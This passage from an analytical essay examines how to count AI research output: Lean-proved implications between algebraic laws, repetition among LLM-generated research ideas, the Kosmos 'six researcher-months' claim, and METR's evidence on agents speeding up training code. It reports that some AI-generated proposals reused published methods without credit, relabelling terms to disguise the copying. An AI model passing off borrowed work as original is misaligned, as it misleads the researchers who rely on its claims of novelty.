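The 22 million statements did not each need a separate proof, because if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. Suppose 100 laws form a chain in which each implies the next. Proving those 99 implications establishes 4,950, one for every pair of laws in the chain. If the last law also implies the first, all 100 are equivalent, and 100 proofs establish 9,900 implications.

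False implications can also be derived from one another. If A implies B but not C, then B cannot imply C, because A would then imply C through B. To show that A does not imply C, one needs only a single operation that obeys A but not C. The same operation can refute many other implications. A search of operations on at most four elements found 524 that together refuted 13.6 million of the 13.9 million false implications.

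The project also saved work through symmetry. Reversing the order of the operation's inputs turns each law into its mirror image, and if A implies B, the mirror image of A implies the mirror image of B. Because of chains and mirror images, the contributors needed to prove only a small share of the statements directly.

| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible implications between different laws | 22,028,942 |
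| Possible implications after merging equivalent laws | 2,000,810 |
| Statements proved directly in Lean | 597,582 |
| True implications among those proved directly | 10,657 |

The second row follows from the project's finding that the 4,694 laws fall into 1,415 groups of equivalent laws. The last two rows show that most of the direct proofs, 586,925 of them, established that an implication was false. Ordinary programs outside Lean derived the other 21.4 million answers by following the chains and mirror images. Someone who accepts only what Lean has checked would count about 600,000 verified results, but most people would also trust the simple programs that derived the rest.

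Most of the true implications have the same explanation. The largest group contains 1,496 laws equivalent to x = y, which holds only when there is just one element. With one element, every equation is true, so each law in this group implies all 4,694. That accounts for 7.0 million of the 8.2 million true implications, or 86%, if we count each law as implying itself. A mathematician who knows which laws belong to the group can grasp all 7 million at once. But membership can be hard to prove. For the law x = (y ◇ x) ◇ ((x ◇ z) ◇ z), people had found proofs only with computer assistance, and the project had to rework one to make it readable.

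### The smallest set that gives the rest

The project suggests another way to count machine output, by the size of the smallest set of statements from which all the others follow. The project's 10,657 direct proofs form a generating set for the true implications, meaning that the rest follow from them, though a smaller generating set might exist.

This unit is much harder to inflate than a raw count. Adding a million easy consequences of a theorem doesn't change the size of the smallest generating set. Splitting a theorem into parts could still increase it, unless one part implies the others. Under this method, the short corollaries in OpenAI's October manuscripts would not count as separate results.

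The choice of what to count can greatly change the estimated burden on people. Suppose, for illustration, that a mathematician needs an hour to understand each proof and works 2,000 hours a year. Studying 8.2 million implications one by one would take her about 4,000 years. Studying the 10,657 direct proofs would take a little over five, and she could then work out any of the other true implications by following chains of the proved ones.

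But the answer depends on which steps count as "following". The project allowed only chains and mirror images, and because it had already settled every implication, a computer could in principle find the smallest set under those rules. If we allowed every valid deduction, the smallest set would be empty, because every proved implication follows from the definitions and ordinary logic. The same would be true of any list of proved theorems. Useful rules have to allow only steps that people find easy.

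When deduction is unlimited, no program can always find the size of the smallest set. If a list contains only the claim that law A implies law B, the smallest set is empty when the claim is provable and contains just that claim when it is false. A program that always gave the correct size would therefore determine, for any two laws, whether one implies the other. Bolan and colleagues note that this problem is undecidable in general, meaning no program can answer it correctly for every pair.

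The difficulty is in showing that A does not imply B. If A implies B, a finite number of substitutions will turn one side of B into the other, so a program that tries every sequence of substitutions will eventually find a proof. If A does not imply B, that search may continue forever without ever ruling out a proof. People can still settle particular cases by other means, as the project did for all 22 million. But for a list of new theorems, the size of any known generating set is only an upper limit on the size of the smallest one, and it may fall when somebody discovers that one theorem follows from another.

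The project also considered a second version of the task, in which the operations act on a finite number of elements. When Bolan and colleagues published their report in December 2025, two implications in this version were still open. They are mirror images, so one proof would settle both, which shows that statements can overlap before anyone has an answer.

### Why derivable facts are worth having

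A statement that follows from others can still take a lot of work to prove. The hardest of the 22 million questions was whether law 1729 implies law 817. It does not, but proving this took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean. If we treated everything deducible from existing knowledge as already known, this result would add nothing to the count.

Derived facts also save people time. A table of the road distances between 100 towns has 4,950 entries. A driver could work out all of them from a map showing a few hundred roads, but the table is useful because looking up a distance is much quicker than calculating it. Likewise, a mathematician who wants to know whether one law implies another can check the project's list instead of tracing a chain of proofs.

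The AlphaFold database is an extreme case because anyone with the program and a list of protein sequences could reproduce its 214 million predicted structures. A very permissive rule would therefore count only the program and the list. But repeating the calculations would take a lot of computing, and a biologist who needs one structure can download it immediately. GNoME's crystals contain more than their recipe because swapping elements in a known structure produces a candidate without showing whether it is stable. Even an entry with a familiar structure therefore contains a new claim that a chemist could test.

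Some consequences of known facts remain unnoticed because nobody has put the facts together. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson observed that one group of papers linked fish oil to changes in the blood such as lower viscosity, while another linked high viscosity to Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood flow to the fingers is restricted. The two groups of papers hardly cited each other. He suggested that fish oil might help patients with the syndrome, which doctors could then test. Both links were already in print, so his suggestion might have been left out of a count that excluded everything derivable from the existing literature.

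## Novel ideas: 4,000 generated proposals and how few were distinct

Swanson's suggestion about fish oil was an idea rather than a result, because nobody had yet tested it on patients. Language models can write thousands of ideas. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 short proposals on each of seven research topics, including social bias, computer code and mathematics. Every proposal described a new way of prompting a language model, which means wording its instructions so that it does a task better. On average, only about 200 of the 4,000 proposals on each topic, or 5%, were distinct.

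The model repeated itself despite attempts to prevent it. Each prompt listed the titles of all previous ideas with an instruction to avoid them, and half also included ten randomly chosen papers to encourage variety.

### What counts as a duplicate

Si and colleagues compared the proposals automatically. A small language model converted each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two proposals with vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

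cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Texts with nearly the same meaning score close to 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0. Si and colleagues counted a proposal as a duplicate if it scored above 0.8 against any earlier proposal on the same topic, a threshold they chose after reading pairs of proposals.

They published some of the pairs, which are all about measuring how confident a language model is in its answers. "Fractal Uncertainty Decomposition" and "Semantic Fractal Decomposition" scored 0.81, so they count as one idea. "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting" scored 0.77, so they count as two, although both have the model consider several answers at once and work out its confidence from the whole set. A third pair, whose titles have less in common, scored 0.70. If we compare proposals only within these pairs, the six count as six ideas at a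 threshold of 0.85, five at 0.8, four at 0.75 and three at 0.65.

The number of distinct proposals also depends on their order. Suppose B resembles both A and C, but A and C do not resemble each other. If the model writes them in the order A, B, C, only A counts as distinct, because B resembles A and C resembles B. If it writes A, C, B, both A and C count.

### How repeats accumulate

Suppose a model has K ideas and is equally likely to produce any of them each time. One draw misses a particular idea with probability 1 − 1/K, and N draws all miss it with probability (1 − 1/K)^N, which is close to e^(−N/K). The expected number of distinct ideas after N draws is therefore about

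D = K(1 − e^(−N/K))

If K is 200, the first 200 draws produce about 126 distinct ideas, and all later draws can add only 74 more. Finding all 200 takes about 1,180 draws on average, so in a typical run of 4,000, the last 2,800 or so would add nothing.

The same formula also describes a model that never runs out of ideas. Suppose any two of its proposals have a 1 in 200 chance of scoring above the similarity threshold, perhaps because they share vocabulary. A new proposal counts as distinct only if it matches no earlier one. If the matches are independent, its chance of being distinct falls from 99.5% for the second proposal to about 1 in 500 million for the 4,000th, and the number of distinct proposals again levels off at 200. A plateau can therefore reflect the similarity rule as well as the model, and raising the threshold would raise the plateau.

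Real models produce some ideas more often than others, so common ideas soon repeat, while new rare ones keep appearing for much longer. Suppose the idea at rank r is 1/r² as likely as the most common one, so the second is a quarter as likely and the third a ninth. After N draws, the model has usually produced the ideas expected to appear at least once, and their number grows in proportion to √N. Doubling the output then increases the number of distinct ideas by 41%, as in Rescher's formula with an exponent of a half. More generally, if the probability falls as 1/r^a, with a greater than 1, the number of distinct ideas grows as N^(1/a).

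A second experiment gives another point on the curve. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) ran the same generator on other topics, with 500 drafts per topic instead of 4,000, and got 138 distinct ideas per topic. The table compares both results with three growth patterns that each give 200 ideas at 4,000 drafts.

| Drafts | Equal probabilities (K = 200) | Growth as N^0.5 | Growth as N^0.18 | Observed |
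|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 126 | 45 | 117 | – |
| 500 | 184 | 71 | 138 | 138 |
| 1,000 | 199 | 100 | 156 | – |
| 4,000 | 200 | 200 | 200 | about 200 |
| 8,000 | 200 | 283 | 226 | – |

Neither equal probabilities nor square-root growth fits the result for 500 drafts. The power of 0.18 fits because it was chosen to pass through both points, so the fit is not evidence that growth follows a power law. Si and colleagues report that their count levelled off, so 226 may be too high for 8,000 drafts.

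If the two sets of topics are comparable, the first 500 drafts yielded one distinct idea for every 3.6 drafts, and the next 3,500 yielded one for every 56. The average yield of 5% therefore overstates how many distinct ideas further drafts would add. If the number of distinct ideas grows as the number of drafts raised to the power of 0.18, and human capacity stays the same, a system that doubled its drafts every year would double the gap measured in drafts each year but widen the gap in distinct ideas by only 13%.

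### Estimating how many ideas remain

Ecologists face a similar problem when they want to know how many fish live in a lake. They catch 100 fish, mark them, release them and later catch another 100. If 50 of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about half of the population, so the lake holds roughly 200 fish. This method is called capture–recapture. For two batches containing n₁ and n₂ distinct ideas, with m ideas in both, the estimate is

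K ≈ n₁n₂ / m

If two batches of 100 distinct ideas had only 10 in common, the estimate would be 1,000.

This estimate is too low when some ideas are more likely than others, because the popular ones tend to appear in both batches. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao uses the rarest ideas instead. If f₁ ideas have appeared exactly once and f₂ exactly twice, at least about f₁²/(2f₂) ideas remain unseen. Suppose 40 of the 200 distinct ideas had appeared once and 20 twice. At least 40 more would probably remain unseen, and the chance that the next draft contained one of them would be about 40/4,000, or 1%.

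Both methods assume independent draws. Telling a model to avoid its earlier titles should reduce repetition and make the pool look larger than it is.

The same methods work for human ideas, and Laura Kornish and Karl Ulrich applied capture–recapture reasoning to collections of them in 2011. Si and colleagues collected too few human ideas to do this. They asked 49 researchers for one idea each, which gave between 4 and 11 ideas per topic and 173 pairs of ideas on the same topic. If people had also been drawing on only 200 equally likely ideas per topic, there would still have been a 42% chance of seeing no repeats. The experiment shows that the model repeats itself a great deal, but not whether 4,000 proposals from people would contain more than 200 distinct ideas.

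### Comparing AI ideas with human papers

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, made a much larger comparison with human work. They used five language models and five methods to generate 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer treatment to offshore wind power. The methods ranged from a single prompt to a tournament in which several AI agents proposed, ranked and revised hypotheses. Each run started from five related papers, and every method included a request for novel ideas.

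| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between items in the same research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the centre of the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score, relative to the same area and year | 0.387 | 0.492 |

Distance here is 1 minus the cosine similarity. The human papers in the first row are the starting papers, and those in the other rows are later papers that cited at least one of them.

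The AI ideas score lower on all four measures, but some of the comparisons are uneven. A later paper may cite a starting paper for a single technique and otherwise deal with a different subject, while the AI ideas began from all five papers. We would therefore expect the human papers to be further from the starting papers even if the AI ideas were equally adventurous. Writing style may also explain part of the first difference, because five models wrote all the AI ideas and thousands of people wrote the papers.

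The citation comparison is the weakest. AI ideas have no citations, so Tang and Yang gave each one the average score of the 20 most similar human papers. When they tested this method on human papers, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was only 0.155.

The first row is also a poor measure of duplication. If a set of 4,000 proposals contained 200 ideas, each repeated 20 times, only 19 of the other 3,999 proposals would be identical to any given one. Removing all the duplicates would therefore raise the average distance between proposals by just 0.5%. The 7.5% difference in breadth, like the narrowing that Hao and colleagues measured in published papers, is a difference in distance and can't be used to count redundant ideas.

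Asking for unusual ideas did not necessarily make them more varied, because ideas can all differ from the starting papers in similar ways. In one method, Agent Laboratory, agents were asked for ideas "unlike anything seen before". Their ideas were the furthest from the starting papers (0.382) but also the closest to one another (0.541).

The share of ideas that count as new depends on which part of an idea has to be new. Tang and Yang had a language model separate each idea into a research question and its methods. Only 10.5% of the ideas had a question absent from the five starting papers, while 90.4% had a new method. Both figures would fall if the comparison included the rest of the literature.

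### Newer and different models

GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model released long after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had the narrowest range of ideas of the five models that Tang and Yang tested. The average distance between its ideas was 0.518, compared with 0.585 for the matching human papers and 0.545 for Llama 3.1, a small model from 2024. On predicted citations, however, GPT-5.4 was level with the human papers. Tang and Yang did not count duplicates, so we can't tell from their results how many of 4,000 proposals from GPT-5.4 would pass the 0.8 rule.

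Using several models increases variety only somewhat. The average distance between ideas in the same area was about 0.55 within a single model and 0.570 between two different models. That increase closes about 40% of the gap to the distance between human papers.

Capture–recapture could estimate the number of distinct ideas. If each of five models had a pool of 200 ideas on a topic, together they could have from 200 distinct ideas, if the pools were identical, to 1,000, if they did not overlap. Knowing how many ideas any two models shared would narrow the range considerably.

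### Ideas that were already in print

An idea can differ from everything else in a model's output and still repeat a published paper. Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to assume that AI-generated research was copied and to look for the sources. The experts examined 36 new proposals from Si and colleagues' generator and 14 examples that developers had published to demonstrate their systems. They looked for methods that matched an existing paper step by step, or that took a significant portion from two or three papers without credit.

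Researchers who wrote the source papers confirmed such borrowing in 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. Including cases in which they could not be reached, the figure was 36%. Confirmed borrowing was more common in the published examples (5 of 14) than in the new proposals (7 of 36).

One of the examples, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", followed the method of a 2023 paper on measuring a model's confidence but used different terms, such as "resonance graph" for "weighted adjacency matrix". The reviewers in the original experiment had not noticed the match.

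People who are told to expect copying may see it too readily, and the researchers who wrote the source papers lowered four of the ratings by at least two points on a five-point scale. The study also had no human proposals for comparison. Si and colleagues had removed one of their 50 human ideas because it paraphrased a published abstract, but they did not tell reviewers to search the remaining 49 for copying. The 24% is a reasonable estimate of how often these systems borrow, but we cannot tell from it whether people borrow less.

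If the rate for the new proposals (19%) applied to all 200 distinct ideas on a topic, about 160 would remain, or 4% of the original 4,000. The 160 is probably an upper limit, because the 19% rate includes only confirmed cases.

### Limits of automatic novelty checks

The generator already had a novelty check. For each proposal, it searched an academic database, picked the ten most similar papers, and used a language model to judge whether any was substantially the same. This removed only about 1% of proposals.

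To find out why such checks miss so much, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers. A language model given both a copy and its source recognised the match about 89% of the time. When models had to find the source through a search engine, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 51% of the time and GPT-4o 69%. On a subset of 36 copies, the plagiarism detector Turnitin and the academic search system OpenScholar caught none. Finding the right paper is evidently harder than recognising it. The test contained no original proposals, so it does not measure how often these methods would wrongly flag a new idea as copied.

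Language models are also unreliable when asked to score novelty directly. *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation* (2025) warns that the same idea may receive contradictory ratings when phrased differently. Si and colleagues tested whether models could predict which ideas experts would place in the top or bottom quarter for overall quality. The best model was right 53.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But a second group of experts was right only 56.1% of the time, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in judging ideas before anyone has tried them.

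Some newer systems search more widely. In *Rethinking the AI Scientist*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) describe one that can check a finding against patents and clinical trials as well as papers. They still list automatic novelty assessment and limited access to the literature among its constraints.

### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

In the original experiment, expert reviewers who did not know the source of each idea gave the AI ideas an average novelty score of 5.64 out of 10, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas. An automatic ranking had selected the AI ideas from the top of a large pool. Most of the researchers who wrote the human ideas came up with their idea during the study, and on average they rated it at about the top 43% of their past ideas. The experiment therefore compared a model's top-ranked ideas with fairly ordinary ideas from people.

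A reviewer who reads a few proposals also cannot tell how many similar ones the model has written. The tenth "quantum superposition" proposal may seem highly original to someone who has not read the other nine.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) followed up with *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, for which they recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones, assigned at random within each researcher's preferred topics. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about it. They could change details of the experiments, such as the data, but not the proposed method. New reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

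| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The scores of the AI ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas ended with higher scores on each measure, but with only 43 projects, those final differences could be due to chance.

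The fall in effectiveness is easy to explain, since the first reviewers had to guess whether a method would work and the second group saw the results. The fall in novelty is more surprising because the methods had not changed. The first reviewers may have given proposals credit for imaginative descriptions, which mattered less once reviewers could read a full paper. In six AI projects, the researchers had also replaced a planned human evaluation with a cheaper automatic one, but leaving those projects out did not change the conclusions.

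Proposals' initial scores were only weakly correlated with their scores after the projects were carried out, so choosing the highest-scoring proposals would not reliably find the best projects. Finding out which of the 200 distinct ideas worked might require trying them all. At 103 hours each, that would take 20,600 hours, or about ten years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. Without the similarity filter, trying all 4,000 would take more than 200 years. Reviewers in the first experiment spent only 32 minutes on each proposal, so reviewing 200 would take about 107 hours and reviewing 4,000 about 2,100 hours.

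### Enlarging the pool

The figure of 200 comes from one model with one set of prompts, and other setups might produce more distinct ideas. The simplest change is to ask about more topics. Seven topics gave about 1,400 distinct ideas in total, assuming none appeared under two topics. Some overlap may have been missed, because Si and colleagues looked for duplicates only within each topic. For example, a method for reducing factual errors could easily resemble one for measuring a model's confidence.

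Access to more literature can also move ideas further from the starting papers. In Tang and Yang's experiments, ideas from a single prompt without a search tool had an average distance of 0.265 from those papers, compared with 0.313 to 0.382 for the four methods that could search for more. However, the ideas from these four methods were not consistently further from one another. Conversations between several AI agents may also help. Ueda, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation*, cite earlier work in which structured dialogues made ideas more novel and feasible.

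The best evidence for a larger pool comes from *IDEAgent*, which presents a system that searches for good, distinct ideas and repairs weak ones as it searches. The paper measures success by the size of the largest set of ideas that all pass a quality threshold and all differ from each other. Unlike the rule that compares each proposal with earlier ones, this measure does not depend on the order of the ideas. Across 32 computer science topics, the system scored 3.89 times as high as the best alternative.

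The system found at least one acceptable idea on eight times as many topics as the alternative, but from a low base, since with 32 topics the alternative can have succeeded on at most four. The result shows that a better search can find more distinct ideas with the same kind of model, but not how large the pool of ideas is or whether they are new to the literature. A search that rewards differences between proposals may also reward differences in wording, so a phrase like "resonance graph" could count as a new idea.

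## Diminishing returns: algorithm improvements and claims of researcher-months

The company Edison Scientific describes the output of its system Kosmos in researcher time, as Hassabis did for AlphaFold. Given a dataset and a research goal, Kosmos works for up to 12 hours, alternating between data analysis, literature searches and new hypotheses, then writes up its findings. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) estimate that one run equals about six months of a scientist's work and report that 79.4% of the checked statements were accurate.

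### Where the six months come from

The six-month figure is the rounded average of seven estimates (6.14 months, with a standard deviation of 2.5) from academic groups that worked with the company. The groups looked at what a 20-cycle run had found and judged how long they would have needed to find it themselves, but nobody timed a scientist doing the work.

Mitchener and colleagues also calculated a figure from the system's activity. An average run reads 1,500 papers and carries out 166 data analyses. They assumed that an expert takes 15 minutes to read a paper and 2 hours to do an analysis, and works 174 hours a month. For an average run, this gives

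(1,500 × 0.25 + 166 × 2) / 174 = 4.1 months

Reading accounts for more than half of the total. If each paper took five minutes, the total would be 2.6 months. An expert would probably skip most of the 1,500 papers, so the calculation estimates how long a person would take to work the way Kosmos does, not how quickly a person could reach the same findings.

For the accuracy figure, experts took 102 statements from three reports and tried to reproduce them or support them from the literature. They confirmed about 85% of the statements based on data analysis and 82% of those based on the literature, but only 58% of the interpretations, which tell a scientist what the findings mean. A run typically produces three or four accounts of a discovery, each with about 25 claims. At the average accuracy, 15 to 21 of the run's claims would be wrong.

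### Effort and knowledge

A program can save people years of effort without teaching them anything. In 1873 William Shanks published 707 decimal places of pi after years of calculation by hand, but everything after the 527th place was wrong. A laptop can now produce the correct digits in a fraction of a second. If we measure the program's output in researcher time, each run counts as years of work, even a second run that produces the same digits.

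The seven discoveries that Mitchener and colleagues chose to present show the same problem. At the average estimate, seven runs come to 43 researcher-months. Three of the discoveries reproduced findings that people had already made. These are good evidence that the system works, but they add about 18 months to the total without adding a new result. Two others gave new support to existing discoveries, one was a new method of analysis, and one was a mechanism that the researchers who collected the data had not identified. The same output can therefore be counted as 43 researcher-months, four novel contributions or one new discovery.

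Researcher time is also an unstable unit. If the academic groups had already been using AI for their literature searches, they would presumably have given lower estimates for the same findings. Better tools for people would then reduce the measured output of Kosmos even if its reports stayed the same.

Even in researcher-months, returns seem to diminish within a run. The groups' time estimates roughly doubled between cycle 5 and cycle 20, so the first five cycles were worth about as much as the next fifteen. Mitchener and colleagues report that the number of valuable findings grew linearly over the same range, so the later findings may have been ones that people could reach more quickly.

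### The apple-picking model

If one run is worth six months, two runs may be worth less than a year. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains why by comparing the possible improvements to an algorithm with apples on a tree. People can reach all the apples, but an AI agent can reach only those near the ground, which make up a share λ of the total.

Both search at random, so each small amount of effort finds a fixed proportion of the reachable apples still on the tree. Someone who finds apples at rate r has left a share e^(−rx) of them after x units of effort, which is the same kind of curve as the formula for repeated ideas in the previous section. If people find apples at rate h and spend H units of effort, and agents find them at rate a and spend A units, then

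share of apples left = λe^(−hH − aA) + (1 − λ)e^(−hH)

The first term represents the low apples, which people and agents both pick. The second represents the high apples, which only people can pick, so it does not include A.

Suppose the agent can reach 40% of the apples (λ = 0.4) and searches ten times as fast as a person for the same money (a = 1, h = 0.1).

| Units of effort | Share found by the agent alone | Share found by the human alone |
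|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.86 |

The agent makes much faster progress at first, but the human catches up at about five units and keeps improving. A second agent run of five units would add only 0.003, while another five units of human work would add 0.24.

The agent and the human also find less together than the sum of their separate totals. If each spends five units on the same tree, together they find 0.63 of the apples, not the sum of 0.79, because both pick low apples. The best plan is to use the agent until an extra unit of human effort would find as much as another unit of the agent's, which happens here after about 1.8 units, and then switch to the human. With ten units to spend, this plan finds 0.71 of the apples, more than either could find alone.

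The model also gives the agent a value in human time. However long people have already worked on the tree, the agent can clear 40% of what remains, which would take a person 5.1 units of effort. People then continue at their usual rate from a better starting point. This is the main difference from most economic models of AI research, in which AI speeds up or replaces researchers and progress accelerates permanently.

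In one passage, Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents in March 2026 were worth about a week of professional work on a well-studied algorithm. In another, they put it at around a month, which they describe as a very loose reading of the evidence. They acknowledge that people don't search at random and may focus on improvements that are harder to reach, and that their model leaves out people who use AI as an assistant.

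### Karpathy's automated runs

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, had an agent improve the training code of a small language model for two days. According to *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026), the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Together, the changes cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%.

The yield was 2.9%, and the average change saved about 0.6%. The ideas behind the changes were also minor. The changes Cunningham and Shetty list include adjusted constants in the training method, an extra multiplier and even different random seeds (the arbitrary numbers that start a program's random choices). A lucky seed can improve a score, but people learn nothing from it about how to train a model.

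Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods that try settings automatically. He replied that his agent could write any code and learn from earlier experiments. Both can be right, because an agent that can rewrite a whole program may still spend most of its time adjusting numeric settings.

Shortly before the automated run, switching to a different set of training texts had cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02, according to the leaderboard in Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025). That one change saved 27%, more than twice as much as the agent's 20 changes combined.

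The result fits the apple-picking model but hardly tests it. To tell whether the agent was running out of improvements, we would need to know whether most of the 20 it found came early in the 700 experiments or were spread evenly through them.

### The nanoGPT speed contest

A public contest provides a longer history. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors. In *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, METR (2026) classified the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, these records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

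Much of this progress did not require new knowledge. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, techniques adapted from elsewhere contributed a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest contributed a factor of 1.6. Together they made training roughly 31 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, the borrowed techniques account for 55% of the speedup and the inventions for 14%. The speedup is therefore a poor measure of discovery, because it mostly reflects how quickly the contestants caught up with published research.

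Four of the records credited an AI system alongside a human. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, but warns that randomly chosen recent human records would look much the same. We also don't know how many failed attempts preceded the four. One of the AI systems found that the training program had been ignoring a setting for months without anyone noticing, which suggests that some easy improvements remain because nobody has looked for them.

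In July, METR (2026) gave six models up to $10,000 each and five days to improve on the contest's 78th record. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR re-ran the final programs. The largest lasting gains were about 1.5% from Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% from GPT-5.5.

For comparison, METR interviewed two leading contestants and had a language model estimate the work behind each record. It concluded that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500 at $150 an hour, for each 1% improvement. At that rate, $10,000 of human work would buy about 4%. METR defines the expenditure horizon as the spending at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement, and estimates it at $3,300 for Opus 4.8. The horizon falls to $120 if human work costs only $1,000 for each 1%, and rises to $14,400 if it costs $10,000.

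The agents' gains came early and then slowed, roughly as the apple-picking model predicts. For the newer models, though, each doubling of spending kept adding about the same improvement even when spending reached thousands of dollars, so further spending still helped, but less per dollar. Each model had only one run, and most of the money went to experiments that METR thinks the agents ran inefficiently. The starting program already included improvements made by AI, which may have left fewer that the agents could find. Cunningham and Shetty work at METR, so this is not an independent test of their apple-picking model.

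GPT-5.5's run produced about 650 versions of the program, but most were combinations of the same few settings. METR lists five main changes. The contest's maintainer would accept four of them and called two of them good optimisations. The maintainer also said that the agents' changes in general were "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. People who want to understand what GPT-5.5 discovered therefore have two to five things to learn.

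### Seven algorithm series

If agents were discovering better algorithms much faster than people, public records should be improving faster. In August 2026 METR checked seven long-running series of these records and found no clear acceleration in any of them.

| Series | Recent progress |
|---|---|
| nanoGPT training time | Regular records since September 2025, with five in total credited to AI |
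| CIFAR-10, time to train an image classifier | An AI system cut the 2.59-second record by about 23% |
| Stockfish, strength of a chess program | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 |
| Gurobi, speed of an optimisation program | Yearly gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% from 2022 to 2025 |
| MIPLIB, best solutions to a library of optimisation problems | Largest waves of improvement in 2019 and 2020 |
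| Hutter Prize, compression of a Wikipedia file | No new record since October 2023 |
| Matrix multiplication exponent | From 2.3737 to 2.3713 since 2010 |

Gurobi's 2026 release had not yet appeared, and the Hutter Prize and the matrix exponent change too rarely to have shown an acceleration that year, so the evidence against one rests mainly on the other four measures. A small one-off jump would also be hard to see, because human contestants had already cut nanoGPT's training time by more than half since January 2025. METR's *Notes* page listed no update of the series by 22 November, so the finding does not cover the models released in the autumn.

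METR still considers the result a puzzle, because an AI method had improved the best known solutions to all five optimisation problems its developers tried in January. The result is more puzzling because, in the same analysis, reports of software vulnerabilities rose sharply and mathematics probably accelerated somewhat.

One possible explanation is secrecy, since AI companies have good reason to keep better training methods to themselves. They have also announced some gains outside public contests. Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 had helped make text generation more than 15% more efficient. Anthropic limits how much the public version of one of its models will help with developing advanced language models, so outsiders may have weaker tools for this work than the company's staff. If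 machines often make such discoveries inside companies, public records understate machine production. Secrecy also affects the measure of human understanding, because an improvement known only to a few engineers counts as collectively understood even though nobody else can learn it.

METR's other explanations don't require secrecy. People may have spent far more money on looking for vulnerabilities than on speeding up chess programs. Language models may be less suited to some problems, because of how the models were trained or because of the problems themselves. The data may also be worse in some fields, and poor records tend to hide changes of pace. The series can't show which explanation is right. Spending is probably the easiest to check, since a company could run the same agents with the same budget on problems from each field.

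### Falling returns to human research

People also run out of easy improvements. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, compared the growth of several technologies with the number of researchers working on them. The density of computer chips kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity, the rate of improvement divided by the number of researchers, had fallen by the same factor.

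This conclusion depends on counting improvement in percentages, so that going from 1,000 transistors to 2,000 counts the same as going from a billion to two billion. If we instead count the transistors added per researcher, productivity rose enormously.

The nanoGPT contest has the same ambiguity. METR found that each 1% improvement took people about the same amount of work as the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, which suggests returns were not falling. But 1% was 1.8 seconds at the beginning and 0.9 seconds at the end, so the work needed to save one second doubled. METR calls the stability surprising and doubts it would continue over a wider range. The contestants it interviewed said they had become more skilled while the remaining ideas had become harder to find.

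A standard equation for research, which Cunningham and Shetty take from earlier work by Charles Jones, allows for two causes of diminishing returns:

growth rate of A ∝ R^γ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology and R is the amount of research going on at one time. If β is above zero, improvement gets harder as technology advances, because people have already found the easier ideas. The exponent γ allows for duplicated effort. If γ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If γ is 0.5, doubling them raises the rate by only 41%, because some of them unknowingly duplicate each other's work.

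Duplicated effort may matter more for AI than for people, because a company can start 1,000 copies of an agent at once. A group of 1,000 equally able researchers produces as much as 178 researchers who never overlap if γ is 0.75, and as much as 32 if γ is 0.5. Copies of one model probably duplicate each other's work more than 1,000 people would, since they have the same training and tend to try the same things first. Sharing results would help, and Karpathy wants future agents to work like "a research community" instead of a single student. But coordination can't solve the problem in the apple-picking model, where even 1,000 perfectly coordinated agents couldn't reach the high apples.

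### How new models and new discoveries change the picture

The apple-picking model treats both the agent's reach and the number of apples as fixed. Cunningham and Shetty point out that both change in practice, and how the gap grows depends on how quickly each changes.

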